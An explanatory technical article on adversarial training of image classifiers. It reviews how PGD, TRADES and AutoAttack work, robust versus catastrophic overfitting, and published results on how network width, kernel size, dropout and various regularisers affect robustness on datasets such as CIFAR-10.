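# Kernel size, network width and dropout in adversarial training

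## Adversarial training, its two kinds of overfitting, and the three design choices

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. Ordinary training fits the network to a fixed set of labelled inputs. Adversarial training first alters each input so that the current network does badly on it, then fits the network to the altered input, and repeats both steps until training ends. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, and most of the evidence comes from a few public image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (a far larger set of photographs).

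Two networks given the same adversarial training can differ considerably in robustness, partly because their designs differ. Researchers have run experiments on three design choices in particular, mostly between 2020 and 2024: the size of the network's convolution kernels, its width, and its use of dropout. These experiments use the same few formulas and attacks, and the same few failure modes appear in them.

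### Adversarial examples and how training uses them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The most common rule for images, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, lets the attacker change every colour value by up to ε. A typical budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker can raise or lower each one, whichever does more harm. Some experiments instead bound the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. Budgets under the two rules are not comparable.

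The budget has to be small for the question to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can label that. They also wrote adversarial training in the form that later work adopted, with a maximum inside a minimum:

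min over θ of E [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep even that worst loss low.

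In each training step, the program attacks a batch of inputs with the weights fixed, then updates the weights by gradient descent with the perturbations fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks because their loss has kinks and the attack only approximates the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues still used the method because they found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

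The cheapest approximate attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list g of how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, a perturbation would change it by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so FGSM would find the true maximum in one step. Real losses curve, so FGSM is a good attack only where the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget, which is less likely when the budget is larger.

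Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

Clipping moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, which Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the pixel with value 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stays there if its gradient remains positive. If the gradient becomes negative partway through, because the other pixels have changed too, the pixel's value starts to fall. FGSM moves the pixel straight to 108, using only the gradient at the original image. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would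 do much better.

The extra steps take time, since an attack with N steps needs about N times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks using the same speed-ups for both methods, which took 68.8 minutes with seven-step PGD and about 12 minutes with FGSM. People keep returning to single-step training because it saves this time, even though it can fail.

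### The penalty form of the loss

Many of the experiments on width use a different loss, which separates being right from being stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, gave the general version:

natural loss + λ × (the largest rise in loss that an allowed perturbation causes)

The natural loss is the loss on the unperturbed input, and λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 1, the natural loss cancels out, which leaves the min-max objective above. With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes the average of the natural loss and the worst-case loss, as in the earliest adversarial training.

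Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known method of this family, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They express a classifier's error under attack as the sum of its natural error and its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. In the version used for image classifiers, the penalty is the KL divergence between the class probabilities predicted for the original and perturbed inputs, which measures how much they differ. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so a network can lower it by giving the same wrong answer for both inputs.

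Zhang and colleagues built a toy case in which accuracy and robustness conflict completely. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has a natural error of 0 but an error of 100% under attack, because an attacker can move any input past a flip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more robust even though it ignores the input. The conflict is less severe for real images, but the example shows that too heavy a penalty for non-robustness can favor a useless classifier.

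Zhang and colleagues divide the penalty by λ, so a smaller λ means a stronger penalty, but Wu and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ, so a larger λ means a stronger one. Wu and colleagues give the usual TRADES setting as λ = 6. The values of λ below follow the multiplying convention because it is easier to remember.

### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. For example, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights, its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

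More steps alone do not fix the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, with which the loss levels off after a few iterations, and the right step size differs from network to network. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, even an improved PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, when the true figure was at most 40.22%.

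Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and goes back to the best point so far;
- the same procedure with a loss that rescaling cannot distort, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

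AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

For ordinary adversarial training the correction is smaller, about 3 points for the defences of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, but that still matters when comparing two designs a point or two apart. The correction also varies between networks, so it can change their ranking. Among defences from 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 57.4% and Alayrac and colleagues 56.3%, but AutoAttack reversed the order, giving 54.92% and 56.03%. A small advantage under a short PGD run is therefore weak evidence that one design is more robust. Croce and Hein called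 AutoAttack a minimal test, so it too gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but stops improving, or gets worse, on new data. Adversarial training has two failures with "overfitting" in their names, and people often confuse them.

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test data while robust accuracy on training data keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and showed the typical curve on CIFAR-10. They trained with ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Natural accuracy rose from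 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so someone tracking only natural accuracy or only the training loss would not have noticed the problem.

Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during training on single-step ones. In an example plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and test data. At the same time, accuracy under ten-step PGD crashed, leaving the network defenceless against this stronger attack.

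The collapse is usually total. Wong and colleagues, who coined the term "catastrophic overfitting", found that plain FGSM training ended with a natural accuracy of 85.18% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under 50-step PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also reported an average robust accuracy of 0.00% over five runs, compared with 50.48% for ten-step PGD training. When Wong and colleagues added a random starting point, robust accuracy rose to 44.01%, but it fell back to zero when they also doubled the step size. Researchers still disagreed about the cause when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli wrote their paper.

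| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | Single-step or multi-step | Typically single-step, such as FGSM |
| Shape of the curve | Robust test accuracy peaks, then declines over many epochs | Accuracy under PGD drops towards zero within a few epochs |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Rises on training data, falls on test data | Jumps up on both |
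| How to detect it | Held-out data, with the same attack | A stronger attack; training data will do |

The last row gives a practical test from Rice and colleagues. Running PGD on a batch of training images immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting can't be detected from the training data. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues used a smaller FGSM step, they avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust test accuracy still declined late in training.

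An older observation is probably related to the collapse. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found it more accurate on such examples (87.0% at a budget of 16 levels) than on clean photographs (76.6%), so the attack was making images easier to classify. They attributed this to "label leaking", in which FGSM uses the correct label to build its perturbation and the network can learn to recognise the simple pattern that results. Mądry and colleagues saw similar behaviour at large budgets, and their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness against PGD.

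### Kernel size, width and dropout

A convolutional layer slides small filters over a grid of numbers, at first the image itself and later the feature maps that earlier layers have produced. Each filter covers a square patch of the grid, and the side of that square is the kernel size. A filter normally reads all the channels, or parallel maps, that come in, and writes one channel out. The number of channels or units in a layer is its width. Leaving aside a few minor terms, a layer has

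kernel size² × channels in × channels out

weights. The kernel size enters as a square. So does the width, if a designer scales the incoming and outgoing channels together.

| Design | Weights | Input area behind one output value |
|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 layer, 64 to 64 channels | 36,864 | 3×3 |
| One 7×7 layer, 64 to 64 channels | 200,704 | 7×7 |
| One 3×3 layer, 128 to 128 channels | 147,456 | 3×3 |
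| Three 3×3 layers in a row, 64 channels throughout | 110,592 | 7×7 |

The third column gives the receptive field, the patch of the input that can influence one value of the output. Each added 3×3 layer extends the receptive field by one cell on every side, so two layers cover 5×5 and three cover 7×7, if the filters move one cell at a time. The stack of three has the same receptive field as the single 7×7 layer with 55% of the weights. It is also deeper, with room for two more nonlinear functions between layers, so replacing one with the other changes the depth as well as the kernel size.

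Widening a network increases its number of weights just as fast. Researchers often use WideResNets, which are residual networks (networks with shortcut connections around their blocks) whose channel counts are multiplied by a widening factor. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and a widening factor of 10. The last layers of the base design have 64 channels, like the first row of the table. At a factor of 10, those layers have 640 channels and 3,686,400 weights each, a hundred times as many weights as in the base design.

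If a network with 7×7 kernels turns out more robust than one with 3×3 kernels and the same channel counts, the cause may be the wider view of the larger kernels, or it may be that those layers have more than five times as many weights. To separate the two, an experimenter could widen the 3×3 layer from 64 to 149 channels, which brings its weight count within half a per cent of the 7×7 layer's, but then the widths differ. Channel count, weight count and depth cannot all stay fixed while the kernel size changes, so an experiment on kernel size or width has to state which of them it held fixed.

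The amount of computation is another quantity to hold fixed. It depends on the size of the feature map as well as the number of weights, because a layer applies its weights at every position. On a 32×32 map, the 3×3 layer with 64 channels needs about 38 million multiplications per image and the 7×7 layer about 206 million; on an 8×8 map, both figures fall to a sixteenth. The share of the map that a kernel covers also depends on resolution. A 7×7 kernel covers three quarters of an 8×8 map and under 2% of a 56×56 one.

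Dropout adds no weights. During training, it sets randomly chosen activations (the values that units pass on) to zero, with a new random choice at each step. It is normally switched off at test time. Most software divides the remaining activations by the fraction kept, so at a dropout rate of 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4 with equal probability and still averages 2. Rice and colleagues describe the purpose as preventing units from adapting too closely to one another on the training data. At the same rate, a layer of 16 channels works with about 8 at each step, and one of 640 with about 320. The narrow layer may have too few channels left to work well, which is a reason to expect the effect of dropout to depend on width.

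### The early belief in capacity

The first large experiments indicated that a robust network needs more capacity, meaning room to represent complicated functions, than an ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by factors from 0.5 to 2, which varied the number of weights roughly sixteenfold. They measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on adversarial images to accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, this ratio peaked at an intermediate size, but with it the ratio kept rising as the network grew and approached 1 for the largest models under single-step attacks.

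The trend was less regular under multi-step attacks, and no model came near 1, which limits what the result can support. Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step examples, which gave little protection against stronger attacks. At a budget of 8 levels, one multi-step attack reduced their standard-sized model's accuracy to 3.0%. They suspected that resisting multi-step attacks might take much larger models, but they had not trained any.

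Mądry and colleagues made the stronger case and supported it with a geometric argument. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the small squares that represent the allowed perturbations around them. The boundary has to bend to avoid the squares, and a network needs capacity to represent the bends. On MNIST, they began with a tiny network, with layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn the digits from clean images failed under PGD training and gave the same answer to every input. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide and again found that capacity helped.

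In these scaling experiments, "capacity" meant width, the number of filters and units. Neither group varied the kernel size, and the CIFAR-10 comparison had only two widths. Later researchers nonetheless adopted wide networks as standard for adversarial training, often with a penalty weight λ tuned on a smaller network. Wu and colleagues questioned this practice in 2020, finding that widening a network at a fixed λ improved its natural accuracy but made its predictions easier to change.

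## Robust overfitting and the regularisers tried against it

A network's robustness depends heavily on when its training stops. If a wide network is trained to its peak robustness and a narrow one is trained past its peak, comparing them measures the effect of the schedule as much as that of width. The same applies to any test of kernel size or dropout, so it helps to know how much robustness a network can lose because of the schedule alone and which remedies recover it.

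Rice and colleagues looked for robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They mostly used pre-activation ResNet18s (18-layer residual networks), but used a WRN-28-10 for the main CIFAR-10 run and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets they trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten twice. On ImageNet they further trained robust models that others had released.

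They compared the best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) with the average over the last five epochs. Their paper gives robust error, the share of test inputs misclassified under attack. Subtracting it from 100% gives these robust accuracies:

| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
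| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last one, cut robust error on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

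The ImageNet losses are the largest but deserve the least weight. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the final robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points over five epochs. Natural accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. The paper also gives three different values for the ImageNet ℓ2 budget.

Early stopping accounts for much of the progress claimed for newer training methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code for the full 200 epochs, robust accuracy ended at 49.4%, so the published figure depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint and tested with the same 20-step attack, reached 57.7%.

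Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop training. A ResNet18 stopped this way reached 53.1% test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

### The first drop in the learning rate

The decline on CIFAR-10 closely follows the first abrupt drop in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tested whether smoother schedules would prevent it. They tried many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises and then falls. All four overfitted, and none had a best checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's.

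On SVHN, training began at a learning rate of 0.01, and robust accuracy started to fall before the first learning rate cut. Rice and colleagues took this as a sign that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs had started below it.

The drop in learning rate also produces the peak in robust accuracy. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy was 53.3% when the rate was lowered from 0.1 to the usual 0.01, 54.0% when it was lowered to 0.006, and 50.7% when it was lowered only to 0.05. Small updates evidently improve robust accuracy at first but reduce it later.

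A short training schedule can hide robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained one network on single-step examples for 50 epochs with the cyclic schedule, and it finished at 46.8% robust accuracy. A 200-epoch run with the same kind of attack peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. The short run did well because it ended before the decline, and longer cycles overfitted. When an experiment reports only final accuracies, readers therefore need to know the number of epochs to interpret them.

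### Width and double descent

Rice and colleagues also varied the width of a 28-layer WideResNet, up to a widening factor of 20, the largest their hardware could run. The widest network's robust accuracy was 58.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end of training. Both figures were higher than at a factor of 10, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, raised final robust accuracy by 2.6 points, whereas stopping the narrower network at its best checkpoint raised it by 8.2.

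In ordinary training, test error often follows a curve called double descent as networks grow. It falls, rises when the network is barely large enough to fit the training data, then falls again. Researchers often use the second fall to explain why very large networks overfit so little. Under attack, the test error of Rice and colleagues' final checkpoints followed the same curve. The second fall came earlier than in ordinary training, at a widening factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the training data under attack.

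Double descent does not explain robust overfitting, because it suggests that extra complexity should eventually help. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, yet at every width it reduced robust accuracy on test data, even though the last checkpoint always fitted the training data better than the best one did. The double-descent curve compares networks of different sizes, so it doesn't explain why each network was better partway through its own training.

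A small network may still offer some protection against robust overfitting if training is short. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on a ResNet18 and a WideResNet, each with a 100-epoch and a 200-epoch schedule. Only the ResNet18 on the 100-epoch schedule showed no decline, which they attributed to the combination of shorter training and the network's smaller capacity.

A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the poor test results. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change no faster than their input, on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The networks fitted the training images with provable robustness but did much worse on test images. They had enough capacity for the data available, though a far larger dataset might need larger networks.

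### Weight penalties, altered images and extra data

Rice and colleagues then tried the standard cures for overfitting on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, tuning the strength of each:

- an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss;
- an ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, which adds their squares;
- cutout, which masks a random square of each training image;
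- mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels;
- semi-supervised learning with 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled first.

They mention dropout in their survey of earlier work but trained no network with it, so their finding that early stopping beat the other regularisers does not cover dropout.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Natural accuracy, end of training |
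|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% | 77.0% |

For early stopping, the "end of training" columns show results for the checkpoint chosen using held-out images. The ℓ2 row has two final values because the paper's main text and appendix give different numbers, but both are well below the early-stopping result.

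The two penalties left the overfitting in place at low strength, and at high strength removed it only by restricting the network so much that training and test accuracy converged at a low level. Cutout slowed the decline in test accuracy more as the masked square grew, and worked best with a side of 14 pixels, almost half the width of the image. Mixup came closer to stopping the decline, but lowered natural accuracy by about five points compared with early stopping. Combining any of these four methods with early stopping gave a robust accuracy between 51.4% and 53.7%, almost no better than early stopping alone.

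Extra data was the only remedy that clearly raised peak robust accuracy, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Robust accuracy varied by almost ten points across epochs even after training had settled, so picking the best epoch on the test set overstates the method's performance. Its average at the end of training was no better than with early stopping. However, Carmon and colleagues had already reached 61.5% with a wide network and semi-supervised training, which makes a real gain likely.

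Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, repeated most of these tests on a ResNet18 and found a similar ranking. Early stopping gave 47.7%, cutout 47.1%, mixup 46.1%, and training to the end with no remedy 44.9%. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties did worse than no remedy, with 42.7% and 40.9%.

Early stopping can also lower natural accuracy, which in their results was 75.5% with early stopping and 79.0% after the full run. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had described this trade-off, which arises because natural accuracy keeps improving after robust accuracy has peaked. For the WRN-28-10 of Rice and colleagues, the difference was only half a point.

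### A weight penalty that changes during training

The failure of weight decay may have been due to its fixed strength. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, described each training step as a contest. The gradient of the loss moves the weights towards fitting the data, and the penalty shrinks them. If the gradient dominates, the weights stay large and the network overfits late in training. If the penalty dominates, the network can't fit the data well in the first place. Their method resets the penalty at every step:

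penalty strength = c × (length of the loss gradient) / (length of the weight vector)

The constant c was 0.022 on CIFAR-10. If the loss gradient has length 2 and the weights have length 20, the penalty strength is 0.0022. If the loss gradient shrinks to 0.5, the strength falls to 0.00055. In both cases the penalty's gradient is 2.2% as long as the loss gradient.

Ghiasi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.19% with the best fixed penalty and 50.03% with the adaptive one. Natural accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08%. They stopped training both networks early, using a held-out tenth of the training data, so the gain was in addition to any from early stopping. On five other datasets, the gain in robust accuracy ranged from 0.5 points on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) to 6.9 on Flowers.

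The baseline may have been weak. A comparison table in the same paper lists 48.46% for ordinary PGD training of a WRN-32-10. Measured against that figure, the CIFAR-10 gain would be under two points, although that network was trained with different settings.

On four of the six datasets, the adaptively trained network also scored better on the fixed-penalty objective than the network trained to minimise it, so fixed-penalty training had evidently reached a poor solution. This suggests that robust overfitting comes partly from the path training takes through the possible weights, and not just from the choice of objective.

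### Sharp and flat solutions

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) links robust overfitting to how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights. In its main example, a ResNet18 finished 200 epochs with a robust accuracy of 84% on the training data and 43% on the test data. The researchers shifted the weights in random directions, attacked each shifted network afresh and measured how quickly the loss rose. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, shifting the weights barely changed the loss, so the solution was "flat". After that, the solution became steadily sharper while the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

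TRADES, extra unlabelled data and early stopping all gave flatter solutions than plain PGD training. Early stopping gave the flattest solutions but not the highest test robustness. Robust accuracy on the training data was only about 60% at that point, roughly 20 points lower than at the end of a full run. A method that kept the solution flat while training continued might therefore do better.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to do this by attacking the weights as well as the images:

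min over w of max over v of (average adversarial loss at weights w + v)

Here w is the set of weights and v is a shift in them, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. A training step first attacks the images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss of the whole batch. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, applies the update and removes the shift. One gradient step is enough to find v, so the method adds little computation.

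The limit on v is relative because a network with ReLU units can compute the same function with weights of very different sizes. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged. Ghiasi and colleagues found smaller weights after adaptive weight decay (a total length of 7.11, compared with 35.58), but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the network had learned a simpler function.

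AWP's gain over plain PGD training varies across published comparisons. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues list accuracies of 46.9% for AWP and 42.1% for plain PGD training on a ResNet18. Ghiasi and colleagues list 53.08% and 48.46% on a WRN-32-10, but on CIFAR-100 the two are nearly equal, at 25.16% and 24.76%. Their own method, combined with an optimiser that also seeks flat solutions, reached 54.04% on CIFAR-10, while TRADES reached 53.40%. Neither comparison lists early stopping separately, so early stopping might have produced much of the gains over plain PGD training.

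*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) supports that suspicion. Small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones made it clearly worse. If flatness itself made a network robust, more flatness should have kept helping. The paper's explanation is that resisting large weight shifts uses capacity the network needs to resist perturbed images. Most of AWP's advantage came from preventing the decline after the peak.

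In 2020, Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed learned smoothening, which smooths the network's weights, as a remedy for robust overfitting. Stochastic weight averaging, a related technique, averages the weights from many points in training. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues, a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES and weight averaging reached 28.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. A WRN-32-10 trained with TRADES alone, for a quarter as many epochs, reached 24.90%. Averaging probably helped, but the two runs differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

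### Limited data and other suspected causes

Another explanation for robust overfitting is that the training set is a finite sample, so a network that fits it too closely also learns patterns that appear in it only by chance. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SR-WDRO, a method designed to account for this sampling error. It perturbs the images much as PGD does, then gives more weight to those with the highest losses, within a limit γ.

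With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, SR-WDRO reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 7.75 points to 3.36. Final robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 45.16% with plain PGD training to 48.58%. This was still below the 52.91% that plain training reached at its best checkpoint, so SR-WDRO reduced robust overfitting but did not match early stopping. On a WRN-28-10, SR-WDRO also finished below plain training's peak, at 51.26% compared with 55.64%.

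Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, their training loss is an upper limit on the loss under attack on new data. The proof is weak evidence for their explanation at the settings of their experiments. With γ = 0.1 and 50,000 training images, it requires roughly a thousand neighbourhoods, each with a radius no larger than the attack budget, to cover every possible image. Dozens of CIFAR-10 photographs would then have to be near-copies of one another. The smaller gap, and the benefit of extra images in Rice and colleagues' experiments, are better evidence.

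*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) demonstrates robust overfitting in linear classifiers trained on high-dimensional, noise-free data, so neither deep networks nor faulty labels are necessary for it. Both an ℓ2 penalty and early stopping prevented it. In these models, the harm came from continuing to fit the training data after the classifier already resisted every attack on it.

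Theorists have also linked robust overfitting to the loss function. *PRBench* (2025) summarises a result by Xiao and colleagues that taking the worst case over perturbations makes the loss less smooth and adds a term to the expected gap between training and test performance. In the idealised networks studied in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial risk also rises with training time. The remedy tried there was to combine predictions over noisy copies of each input after discarding extreme values. It kept the risk stable on one-dimensional synthetic data but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

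Hou and colleagues changed the network itself. Their design, Elastic Dictionary Learning, replaces each convolution with a small reconstruction problem, in which the layer searches for a short code that can rebuild its input from a learned set of patterns. Earlier versions minimised the squared error of the reconstruction, which counts an error of 10 a hundred times as much as an error of 1. An attacker can exploit this by strongly disturbing a few values. The elastic version adds the absolute error, which counts an error of 10 only ten times as much as an error of 1, and each layer learns how to balance the two.

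On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, the elastic version of this design reached a robust accuracy of 55.7% at its best and 54.9% at the end of training. The squared-error version peaked at 50.5% and fell to 44.0%, so the reconstruction layers alone did not prevent overfitting. This difference is consistent with the idea that outliers in the feature maps cause some of the overfitting. But Hou and colleagues used the elastic version only for the last 50 of 200 epochs, which left it less time to overfit. Its final accuracy was about seven points above their early-stopped baseline, but that baseline was weak, at 47.7%. Rice and colleagues got 53.1% from early stopping on a similar network, which reduces the advantage to about two points.

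## Width and the strength of the robustness penalty

According to Wu and colleagues, earlier researchers tuned the usual TRADES penalty weight, λ = 6, on a small network, ResNet18, and then used it unchanged on much wider networks. For example, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) kept λ at 6.0 for WRN-58-10, a larger network than the usual WRN-34-10. If the best λ depends on width, comparing two widths at the same λ partly measures how well that λ suits each width.

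Wu and colleagues first suspected this after training WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10 with TRADES at λ = 6 and tracking the two parts of the loss separately. WRN-34-10, the wider network, had a lower natural loss but a higher penalty term. Both differences appeared in the training losses, so overfitting does not explain them. In their paper, first posted in 2020 and published in 2021, they measured the effect on test images and studied how λ should change with width.

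### Correct, stable and robust

A network classifies an image robustly if it gives the correct label for every allowed perturbation. Leaving the image alone is one allowed perturbation, so the network must label the original image correctly and then keep that label throughout the budget:

robust = correct and stable

An image is stable if no allowed perturbation changes its predicted label, whether that label is right or wrong. Wu and colleagues knew of no existing measure of the share of stable images, so they defined one and called it perturbation stability.

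A network can be highly stable without being robust. If it gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label, its perturbation stability is 100%, but its natural and robust accuracy are both 10%. It has to lose some of that stability to learn anything, and Wu and colleagues found that stability gradually fell during training. They argue that the trade-off is between natural accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from both. Natural and robust accuracy can't simply be opposites, since an image has to be classified correctly to count towards robust accuracy.

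The same split helps to explain robust overfitting. With the original TRADES schedule, robust accuracy fell late in training mainly because stability fell, not because performance on unperturbed images got worse. This fits Rice and colleagues' finding that natural accuracy kept rising slightly while robust accuracy fell.

### Three widths and six penalty weights

The main experiment used 34-layer WideResNets with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs. From epoch 75 on, Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate every epoch. This effectively stops training early, because after ten halvings the rate is about a thousandth of its starting value. The schedule therefore limits robust overfitting. They tested with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and repeated each run three times, with these average robust accuracies:

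| λ | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 9 | **48.01%** | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| 12 | 47.87% | **55.61%** | 55.98% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
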